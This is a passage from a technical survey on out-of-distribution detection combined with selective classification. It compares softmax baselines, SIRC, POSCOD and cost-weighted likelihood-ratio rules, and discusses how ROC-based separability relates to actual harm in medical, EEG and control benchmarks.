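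This test was also lenient about outliers, because Franc and colleagues set the required TPR for each pair of datasets to the level the worst detector reached. Detectors got no credit for exceeding that level, and most could meet it without giving up any accuracy. The baseline's selective risk was the same, 0.00676, whether the outliers came from CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet or handwritten digits. The comparison therefore mainly measured how well each detector found the classifier's mistakes. A higher required TPR would give more weight to finding outliers and could change the ranking.

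### Selective classification with OOD data

The combined task usually takes its name from *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022). Selective classification is the older problem of deciding which ID inputs a classifier should answer. In the combined task, the system should reject both OOD inputs and ID inputs that the classifier would get wrong. The detector therefore doesn't need to tell these two groups apart, but it does need to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, a distinction that OOD benchmarks don't measure.

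This partly justifies the softmax baseline. Li and colleagues criticise such scores for treating ambiguous ID images as OOD, and argue that larger models and training on auxiliary outliers do not solve the problem. When a flag only makes the classifier abstain, rejecting an ambiguous image may be the right decision. The other half of their criticism, that the classifier can be confident about an outlier, still applies.

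Xia and Bouganis propose a score called SIRC, which adds information about outliers to the softmax score. With p as the largest softmax probability and t(x) as a second score that is lower for outliers, the combined score is

(1 − p)·(1 + exp(−b·(t(x) − a))).

The constants a and b come from ID data. For typical ID inputs, the second factor is close to 1, so the score ranks inputs almost as the softmax does. As t(x) falls, the factor grows and the input becomes more likely to be rejected. On large image datasets, SIRC consistently matched or beat the softmax baseline, whereas existing OOD detectors did not.

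But SIRC multiplies its two parts, while the optimal rule adds them. If the classifier is completely confident, 1 − p is zero, so the SIRC score is also zero, however strongly t(x) suggests an outlier. The optimal rule would still reject the input if g(x) were large enough.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived an additive rule for a slightly different problem. They limit the share of all inputs that the system rejects, ID and OOD together, and minimise a weighted sum of the remaining errors. Their Lemma 3.1 gives the rule: reject x if

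(1 − c_in − c_out)·(1 − max P(y|x)) + c_out·g(x) > c_in.

Here max P(y|x) is the probability of the most likely ID class, so r(x) = 1 − max P(y|x) when every wrong label has a loss of 1. The constants c_in and c_out are the penalties for rejecting an ID input and for accepting an OOD one. Dividing by 1 − c_in − c_out gives the same weighted sum of r(x) and g(x) as before.

Selective classification and OOD detection are the two extremes of the family of problems the lemma covers. If c_out is zero, outliers do not matter and the rule is Chow's rule for selective classification, which rejects x when 1 − max P(y|x) is above c_in/(1 − c_in). If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the classifier's mistakes have no weight and the rule is the likelihood-ratio test for OOD detection, with a threshold of c_in/(1 − c_in) on g(x).

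Narasimhan and colleagues also show that the softmax baseline can fail badly even when the outliers are just members of a class missing from the training data. Suppose one photograph has a 60% chance of showing an unknown animal, a 30% chance of showing a cat and a 10% chance of showing a dog. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs rescales the last two probabilities to add up to 100%, so it reports a 75% probability of a cat. For a second photograph, with a 70% chance of a cat and a 30% chance of a dog, it reports 70%. The softmax baseline therefore ranks the second photograph as more suspicious, even though it has no chance of showing an unknown animal. The classifier's probabilities are correct for ID inputs in both cases, so better calibration would not help.

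### Estimating both scores

The optimal rule requires r(x) and g(x), and a developer knows neither exactly. The softmax gives an estimate of r(x). For g(x), Narasimhan and colleagues substituted existing OOD scores that need only ID data. They measured the remaining errors, weighting accepted outliers three times as heavily as wrong ID answers, and averaged the results over different rejection rates.

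The results depended heavily on the substitute. With ImageNet as ID, the rule beat the softmax baseline on five of eight outlier datasets when it used a score similar to the one inside ViM. When it used a simpler score, the sum of the absolute values of the network's features, it did worse than the baseline on all eight. Adding a term for g(x) helps only if the term resembles the likelihood ratio. The term's scale matters as well as how it ranks inputs, because the rule adds it to a probability.

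A developer can also estimate g(x) from an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs, as in "When the outliers are unknown". Narasimhan and colleagues did this with CIFAR-100 as ID. The estimated ratio gave the best results on five of seven datasets when the mixture contained the same kind of outliers as the test data, but the ID-only substitutes often did better when the outliers differed.

Franc and colleagues developed the mixture approach further in *SCOD*. They limit the FPR to α and minimise

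(1 − w)·selective risk + w·(1 − TPR),

where w is the relative cost of accepting outliers. The best score is r(x) + w·(1 − α)/(1 − w)·g(x), which does not depend on π. As in the cost form of the Neyman–Pearson problem, the user has put a price on a rate instead of on individual errors.

Their method, POSCOD, has three steps:

- train the classifier on labelled ID data and use its softmax probabilities to estimate r(x);
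- train a second model on the classifier's features to tell labelled ID inputs from the unlabelled mixture, and convert its output into an estimate of g(x);
- add the two scores with the weight from the formula and set the threshold on ID data to meet the FPR limit.

The second step needs a correction that standard methods omit. The mixture also contains ID inputs, so even an ordinary photograph may have come from it. If the labelled set and the mixture are the same size and half of the mixture is OOD, the probability that an input came from the labelled set cannot exceed 2/3, but a standard model allows probabilities up to 1. Franc and colleagues add a constant to the model that lowers this maximum, and the fitted constant also gives an estimate of the share of OOD inputs in the mixture.

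The table shows the combined risk, in percent, from tests of the method with ImageNet as ID and w = 0.5. The risk is averaged over all FPR limits, and lower is better. The last three rows use the same estimate of g(x).

| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| g(x) alone | 14.3 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
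| SIRC | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Weighted sum (POSCOD) | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

The estimated likelihood ratio did worse than the softmax baseline on four of the five datasets, although only the likelihood ratio model had learned from real outliers. On every dataset, adding the two scores roughly halved the combined risk compared with using the better score alone.

The advantage over SIRC comes partly from how one sets the constants. In a separate test, Franc and colleagues trained the model for g(x) on outliers without any ID inputs mixed in, and tuned both rules on the test data. The gap shrank to 5.9 against 6.6 on SSB-hard, and SIRC was very slightly ahead on NINCO. Nobody could tune a deployed system this way, but the test suggests that adding instead of multiplying is only part of the benefit. The developer can also calculate the weight from a formula instead of guessing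 it.

The conditions favoured learning from a mixture. Half of the mixture consisted of outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers. Setting w = 0.5 also gives outliers a lot of weight. At an FPR limit of 10%, the factor in front of g(x) is 0.9. If answering an OOD input incurs the same loss as a wrong ID answer and rejecting it incurs none, that factor corresponds to an OOD prior π of about 47%. At π = 0.05, the factor would be 0.053 and the estimate of g(x) would matter much less.

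### Judging detectors by the failures they catch

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most papers on OOD detection test the wrong thing. The papers' stated purpose is to stop a classifier from failing silently, but they measure how well a detector finds outliers, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. Such a benchmark penalises a detector for flagging an ID photograph that the classifier mislabels, and would reward it for flagging a slightly brightened photograph of a cat that the classifier recognises.

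The obvious alternative is to treat the classifier's mistakes as the positive class and calculate the AUROC for detecting them. Jaeger and colleagues point out that when methods change the classifier as well as the score, each one is evaluated on a different set of mistakes. A method that makes the classifier worse may add mistakes that are easy to detect, and so get a higher AUROC.

They recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve instead. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The area averages this error rate over all thresholds, so it falls when the classifier makes fewer mistakes or the detector catches more of them. For example, ConfidNet trains an extra network to predict whether the classifier is right. On CIFAR-100, it ranked mistakes better than a softmax score averaged over 50 randomly thinned copies of the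 classifier. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged system had an average error rate of 6.7%, against 7.3% for ConfidNet.

Jaeger and colleagues used this measure to evaluate methods from four research fields that had rarely been compared. The tests covered ordinary ID data, image corruptions, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. A softmax score was best or close to best on everything except new classes. Methods from OOD detection had a clear advantage only when the new classes were very different from the old ones, as when a classifier of animals and vehicles was shown house numbers.

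The choice of detector could make a large difference to the error rate. For a classifier trained on groups of CIFAR-100 classes and tested on classes from those groups that it had not seen, the average error rate was 7.0% with the softmax score and 15.8% with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance detects inputs that look different from the training data, many of which the classifier still labels correctly.

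Rounding had also made the softmax score look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, very high probabilities round to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank those inputs. For one accurate classifier on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for finding mistakes from 86% to 95%.

These results do not show how detectors rank when ID mistakes and new classes occur together. In the tests on new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the ID photographs that the classifier mislabelled, to focus on the outliers. The risk–coverage area also gives every error the same weight and averages over all thresholds, including many that no user would choose. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that most evaluations still measure ID mistakes and outliers separately.

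### Testing correct against wrong answers

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma to different hypotheses. The null is that the classifier's answer to x is correct, and the alternative is that it is wrong. Let p_c be the distribution of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w the distribution of inputs it gets wrong, wherever they come from. By the lemma, the best score for detecting wrong answers is p_w(x)/p_c(x).

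This agrees with the rule of Franc, Prusa and Paplham for one choice of losses. Suppose that every wrong answer costs 1, including any answer to an OOD input, and that every rejection costs ε, whether the input is ID or OOD. Setting ε1 = ε3 = ε and ε2 = 1 and writing h for π/(1 − π)·g(x), their rule becomes

(r(x) + h) / (1 + h) > ε.

The left side is the probability that the answer to x is wrong, which rises with p_w(x)/p_c(x). With ε = 0.2, this probability is 0.30 for the ambiguous photograph, 0.22 for the unfamiliar one and 0.14 for the ordinary one, so the decisions are the same as before.

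Heng and Soh's version also covers correct answers to OOD inputs. The loss ε2 applies to every answered OOD input, which makes sense for an image of a house number but not for a brightened image of a cat. Heng and Soh therefore concentrate on covariate shift, where the classifier may still be correct.

With these hypotheses, comparing ROC curves is valid again for a fixed classifier if all wrong answers are equally harmful. But the curve now depends on π, because p_w mixes ID mistakes with outliers. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, outliers made up 69% of the classifier's errors at π = 0.1 and 17% at π = 0.01. A detector that is good at finding house numbers would look much better on the first mixture than on the second.

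To estimate the ratio, Heng and Soh divide the training data into inputs the classifier gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Their version of the nearest-neighbour score compares an input's distances to the two groups, instead of measuring how far it is from all training data. They tested it with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet and six altered versions such as sketches and corrupted photographs. The error rate, averaged over all thresholds, was 9.8% with the ordinary distance and 5.9% with their score.

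The gap between the classifier's two highest raw outputs is a much simpler score. It needs no examples of mistakes and did slightly better, at 5.7%. Combining the two scores reduced the rate to 5.0%. On product reviews the improvement was small, from 13.9% with the softmax score to 13.6% with the best combination.

The misclassified training inputs are a proxy for p_w, just as auxiliary images can be a proxy for p_out. This proxy is reasonable for a sketch of a cat, which the classifier may confuse with a dog for the same reasons it would confuse a photograph of a cat with one. But a house number may lie far from both groups, and then the difference between the two distances is weak evidence of whether the answer is wrong.

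## Whether better separation means less harm

A driving system's camera may record an advertisement in a new style and a mattress lying in the road. Both are OOD and count equally in an ROC curve, but only the failure to detect the mattress is likely to hurt anyone.

Suppose that a tenth of the OOD inputs are harmful if missed, and that two detectors have the same FPR. Detector D catches 95% of the harmless outliers and 10% of the harmful ones. Detector E catches 60% and 90%. Out of 1,000 outliers:

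| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless outliers caught (of 900) | 855 | 540 |
| Harmful outliers caught (of 100) | 10 | 90 |
| TPR | 0.865 | 0.63 |
| Harmful outliers missed | 90 | 10 |

D has the better operating point, but E misses only a ninth as many harmful outliers as D. E is the better detector whenever missing a harmful outlier is more than about 4 times as bad as missing a harmless one.

### A rule for costs that vary by input

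Let c_fa(x) be the average cost of a false alarm on input x, and c_miss(x) the average cost of a miss. If the detector flags x with probability C(x), the expected cost is the sum over all x of

(1 − π)·p_in(x)·c_fa(x)·C(x) + π·p_out(x)·c_miss(x)·(1 − C(x)).

Each x contributes separately, so the detector should flag x when passing it would cost more:

π·p_out(x)·c_miss(x) > (1 − π)·p_in(x)·c_fa(x).

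With constant costs, this is the usual threshold on the likelihood ratio. The two-score rejection rule from the previous section has constant c_miss and c_fa(x) = ε1 − r(x). If both costs are positive, the best score is the likelihood ratio multiplied by c_miss(x)/c_fa(x). For a user who limits the FPR instead of assigning a cost to false alarms, the best score is the likelihood ratio multiplied by c_miss(x) alone, with the threshold set from α.

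In this example, p_in is N(0,1). Nine tenths of the outliers come from N(2,1), and missing one incurs a loss of 1. The rest come from N(−2,1), and missing one incurs a loss of 9. The table compares the two scores at an FPR of 0.05.

| Score | Flags x | TPR | Harmful outliers caught | Cost of misses per 1,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | below −2.77 or above 1.67 | 0.59 | 22% | 1,036 |
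| Likelihood ratio × c_miss(x) | beyond ±1.96 | 0.52 | 52% | 871 |

The likelihood ratio has the higher TPR, but its misses cost 19% more.

The gain requires the input to carry some information about harm. If both kinds of outlier came from N(2,1), c_miss(x) would be 1.8 everywhere, and multiplying by it would not change the ranking. A detector that uses only x could then not flag harmful outliers at a higher rate than the others.

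Fawcett (2006), in *ROC graphs with instance-varying costs*, adapted the ROC curve to this problem. According to *Binarised Regression with Instance-Varying Costs* (2020), the horizontal axis becomes the share of the total possible false-positive cost, and the vertical axis becomes the share of the total possible benefit from true positives. An outlier that costs 50 to miss therefore counts as much as fifty that cost 1 each. With those costs, D's height on the graph falls from 0.865 to 0.23 and E's rises from 0.63 to 0.85.

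To draw this curve, a researcher needs a cost for every test input, and the result may depend on very few of them. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* points out that if a handful of examples account for most of the cost, the numbers of false positives and false negatives are a poor guide to the total. The total then depends mainly on whether the detector gets those few right, and a test set with ten such examples measures that about as precisely as a test set of ten examples in total.

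### Regret and OOD detection

Most researchers have no measure of harm for individual inputs, but they can measure the loss that arises because a predictor lacks the true label probabilities. This loss, called the regret at x, is the expected loss of the predictor's answer minus that of the best possible answer given those probabilities. The conditional risk r(x) is the regret plus the expected loss that no predictor could avoid.

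Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two photographs, using the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. The first photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and the classifier gives each a probability of 50%. Its expected loss is 0.69, but its regret is zero because no other prediction would have a lower expected loss. The second photograph certainly shows a cat, and the classifier gives "cat" only 55%. Its loss is 0.60, and all of that is regret. If the loss counted only wrong labels, the second photograph would have no regret either, since "cat" is the classifier's top choice.

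An ordinary dataset has one label per image, which is not enough to estimate the true probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues therefore used datasets in which many people had labelled each image. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. DCIC is a group of eight datasets that include images of plankton, images of tree species and microscope images. APPA-REAL has photographs of faces, each with several people's guesses of the subject's age.

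They trained networks with fourteen methods for estimating uncertainty and ranked the methods twice, once by AUROC for OOD detection and once by regret. For the regret ranking, the system accepted inputs in order of increasing uncertainty, and they averaged the regret of the accepted inputs over every possible share accepted. They rescaled this average so that 0 meant a perfect ordering and 1 a random one. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The last column compares regret rankings from separate training runs.

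| Data | Regret and near OOD | Regret and far OOD | Regret in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| DCIC (median) | – | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

The DCIC medians exclude three datasets on which the regret ranking was unstable between runs. On CIFAR-10H the regret ranking was very stable, so random variation in training does not explain why it disagrees with the ranking for near-OOD detection. A deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, came first for near-OOD detection and eighth for regret. SWAG, which averages over networks saved late in training, came eleventh for detection and second for regret.

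The correlations are imprecise. If we treat the fourteen methods as a sample of possible methods, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.65. The correlations also depend on the loss, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.53 with two other losses on CIFAR-10H.

The rescaled area measures how well a method orders inputs by regret, not how much regret a user would incur. Evidential networks, which predict a distribution over possible label probabilities, ranked first on CIFAR-10H by the rescaled area and last by the raw one, because they ordered their errors well but had far more regret to begin with. The raw ranking was no closer to the OOD ranking, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.10.

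The most important limitation is that Paplhám and colleagues measured regret only on ID test images. Their results are good evidence that success at OOD detection does not imply that a method can identify where its predictor is weak on ordinary inputs, but they are not evidence about the harm done by outliers. The experiments also used one network architecture per dataset and, in most cases, three training runs.

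### Shifts that are easy to see and shifts that do damage

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-OOD*, measured the harm on OOD inputs directly. They used CT scans from 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer to predict four outcomes, including overall survival and survival without distant spread of the cancer. For each of four scanner settings, including exposure time and slice thickness, they trained models on scans with the more common values and treated the remaining scans as OOD. This gave 16 combinations of outcome and shift, each with 100 ID and 100 OOD test scans.

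They measured accuracy by the C-index, roughly the share of comparable pairs of patients whose order of risk the model predicts correctly. The C-index fell in all 16 combinations, by between 0.001 and 0.299. Their own detector, HazardDev, adds up how far a patient's predicted risk over time lies above the training average. Across the 16 combinations, the correlation between HazardDev's AUROC and the drop in C-index was 0.258 by Pearson's linear correlation and 0.050 by Spearman's rank correlation.

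These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because noise in either the AUROC or the C-index pushes the correlation between them towards zero. HazardDev's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.65 for every combination. With 100 scans of each kind, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08, so much of the variation between combinations could be noise. The C-index is noisy too, especially for regional recurrence, which only 134 of the 2,366 patients had. At that rate, a test set of 100 contains about six cases.

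Changing the exposure time lowered the C-index by 0.040 for overall survival and by 0.299 for survival without distant spread, while HazardDev's AUROC was similar, at 0.62 and 0.65. The change was the same in both cases, so a perfect OOD detector, which uses only the likelihood ratio of the scans, would have had essentially the same ROC curve for both outcomes. Separability therefore cannot measure how much a shift harms a particular prediction, even when the detector is ideal.

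In other settings the two do go together. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) applied 24 kinds of image degradation at five levels of severity. Across the 120 combinations, it found a strong rank correlation between a detector's AUROC and an object-recognition model's loss of accuracy. This is not very surprising, because more severe degradation tends to increase both. For strong degradations, the AUROC levelled off near 100% while the loss of accuracy still varied between kinds, and the paper warns against using AUROC as a calibrated predictor of failure.

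A score can also separate poorly and still be useful. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered recordings of the brain's electrical activity, for example by swapping electrodes or changing the sampling rate. Scores based on a classifier's outputs mostly failed to detect the alterations, while scores from generative models did much better. But both kinds of score predicted how accurate the classifier would be in two diagnostic tasks, where it also made errors on difficult ordinary recordings. Bomatter and Gouk recommend combining the two kinds of score.

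*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found the same division in image classifiers. The GRAM score, which detects unusual correlations among a network's features, separated OOD from ID images with an AUROC of about 90%. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect ID answers was 50%, the same as guessing, while the softmax baseline's was 85%.

A detector can also be too sensitive, raising alarms about shifts that leave accuracy unchanged. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed a test aimed at harmful shifts. It works with models for tabular data that take labelled examples as part of their input, and it judges whole batches:

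- briefly retrain the model's last part to contradict its own predictions on the new batch, while keeping it accurate on a set of labelled ID examples;
- record the final loss on the labelled examples;
- raise an alarm if that loss is unusually low compared with the same procedure on ID batches.

If the new batch resembles the ID data, contradicting the old predictions makes it harder to stay accurate, so the loss stays high. On 14 datasets, the test matched or beat other detectors on harmful shifts and raised far fewer alarms on benign ones. However, Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for their main comparison using known OOD data, which a deployed system would not have. Their proof that the loss falls under shift covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires failed on all ten benchmarks where they estimated it.

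*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes covariate shifts as a continuum, from benign corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed point at which a detector should flag the input.

### When inputs arrive one after another

The rule for varying costs adds up the costs of separate inputs. That is wrong for a robot or a vehicle, where the first alarm may stop the machine, so that later misses do no harm. Suppose a fault lasts 334 steps, and one detector flags the first 200 while another flags the last 200. Both have a TPR of 0.60, but the second raises its first alarm 134 steps late, perhaps after a crash. False alarms also accumulate over a run. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, less than 1% of 500-step runs would have none.

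*OOD-RL-Bench* tests eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each run has up to 500 steps, and a disturbance starts at step 166. The nine disturbances include noisy sensors, a stuck engine control and gradual changes in how the craft moves. Each detector scores every step.

The Lyapunov detector measures how quickly similar stretches of flight diverge, and its score tends to rise during any flight. This rise can inflate an AUROC that compares scores after a disturbance starts with scores before it. The detector's AUROC was 0.901 on runs with a disturbance, but comparing steps after step 166 with earlier ones still gave 0.812 on runs without one. A detector that responded only to disturbances would have scored about 0.5 on those runs.

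The matched-time correction pairs each disturbed run with an undisturbed run that has the same random seed, and uses the undisturbed run's scores from the same steps after step 166 as the ID scores. Both groups then contain the same steps, so a score that depends only on time has an AUROC of 0.5. The Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell to 0.539. The best detector, PEDM, predicts the craft's next state from its current state and action and uses the prediction error as its score. Its AUROC fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

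Once a fault has changed the flight, the two craft may be in different places even when compared at the same time step, so the AUROC also reflects the fault's effects on the flight. A density model of ordinary states detected the stuck engine best, with an AUROC of 0.919, because the fault soon put the craft in unusual states. The model detected those states rather than the fault itself.

A good matched-time AUROC does not guarantee an early alarm either.

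| Detector | Mean matched-time AUROC | Mean delay (of 334 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov | 0.539 | 262 |

The delay is the number of steps from the start of the disturbance to the first alarm, and a run without an alarm counts as 334. PEDM never raised an alarm when the disturbance affected only one of the craft's actions. PEDM was slow partly because it used a strict threshold, the highest score on a set of held-out ID data. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of ID scores, so the table compares threshold rules as well as scores. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms. Short delays can also be misleading. For the disturbance that PEDM never flagged, the fastest detector had an AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so its alarms were probably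 not responses to the disturbance. A fair comparison would fix the rate of false alarms per run and then compare delays. All these results come from one game and one trained agent.

### The case for separability as a target

Researchers who build a general-purpose detector usually do not know which classifier it will protect or how much harm a miss will do. The likelihood ratio depends on neither, so they can defend separability as a target. The ratio stays the same if a team retrains its classifier or predicts a different outcome from the same scans. In some uses, finding the outliers is the only goal, as in the cosmology contest where entrants looked for maps based on different physics. Li and colleagues argue that anyone who wants OOD detection should estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution, rather than substitute a measure of the classifier's uncertainty.

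Provost and Fawcett likewise valued the ROC graph for separating a classifier's performance from costs and class sizes. But they thought it "does a poor job of aiding the choice of classifiers" unless one classifier dominates.

The rule for varying costs partly supports this defence. The likelihood ratio is one of its factors, so a researcher can supply that factor and leave the costs to the user. However, the AUROC does not measure whether a detector's score is good enough to serve as that factor. Suppose one input has a likelihood ratio of 10 and a miss cost of 1, and another has a ratio of 4 and a miss cost of 5. The products are 10 and 20, so the second input is more urgent. A detector that reports the square of the ratio has the same ROC curve, but its products are 100 and 80, which reverses the order. When costs vary, the score has to be proportional to the likelihood ratio, not just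 rank inputs correctly.

The defence is strongest for new classes, where the classifier's answer is always wrong. If all those wrong answers do equal harm, c_miss is constant, and catching more outliers at the same FPR always prevents more harm from them. Paplhám and colleagues' results do not contradict this, since they measured regret only on ID images. The defence is weakest for covariate shift, where many missed outliers do no harm because the predictor still handles them correctly. The CT scans show how much the harm can vary even for a single shift. Li and colleagues accept that many users would prefer a model that still works under mild covariate shift to a detector that flags it.

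Benchmark designers who don't know how much harm each kind of missed outlier causes can still report the TPR for each kind at a common FPR, instead of combining all outliers into one figure. Users can then apply their own weights. A user who knows how common each kind is and how much harm missing it causes can compare D and E using their separate rates (95% and 10% for D, 60% and 90% for E), but not using their combined TPRs of 0.865 and 0.63.
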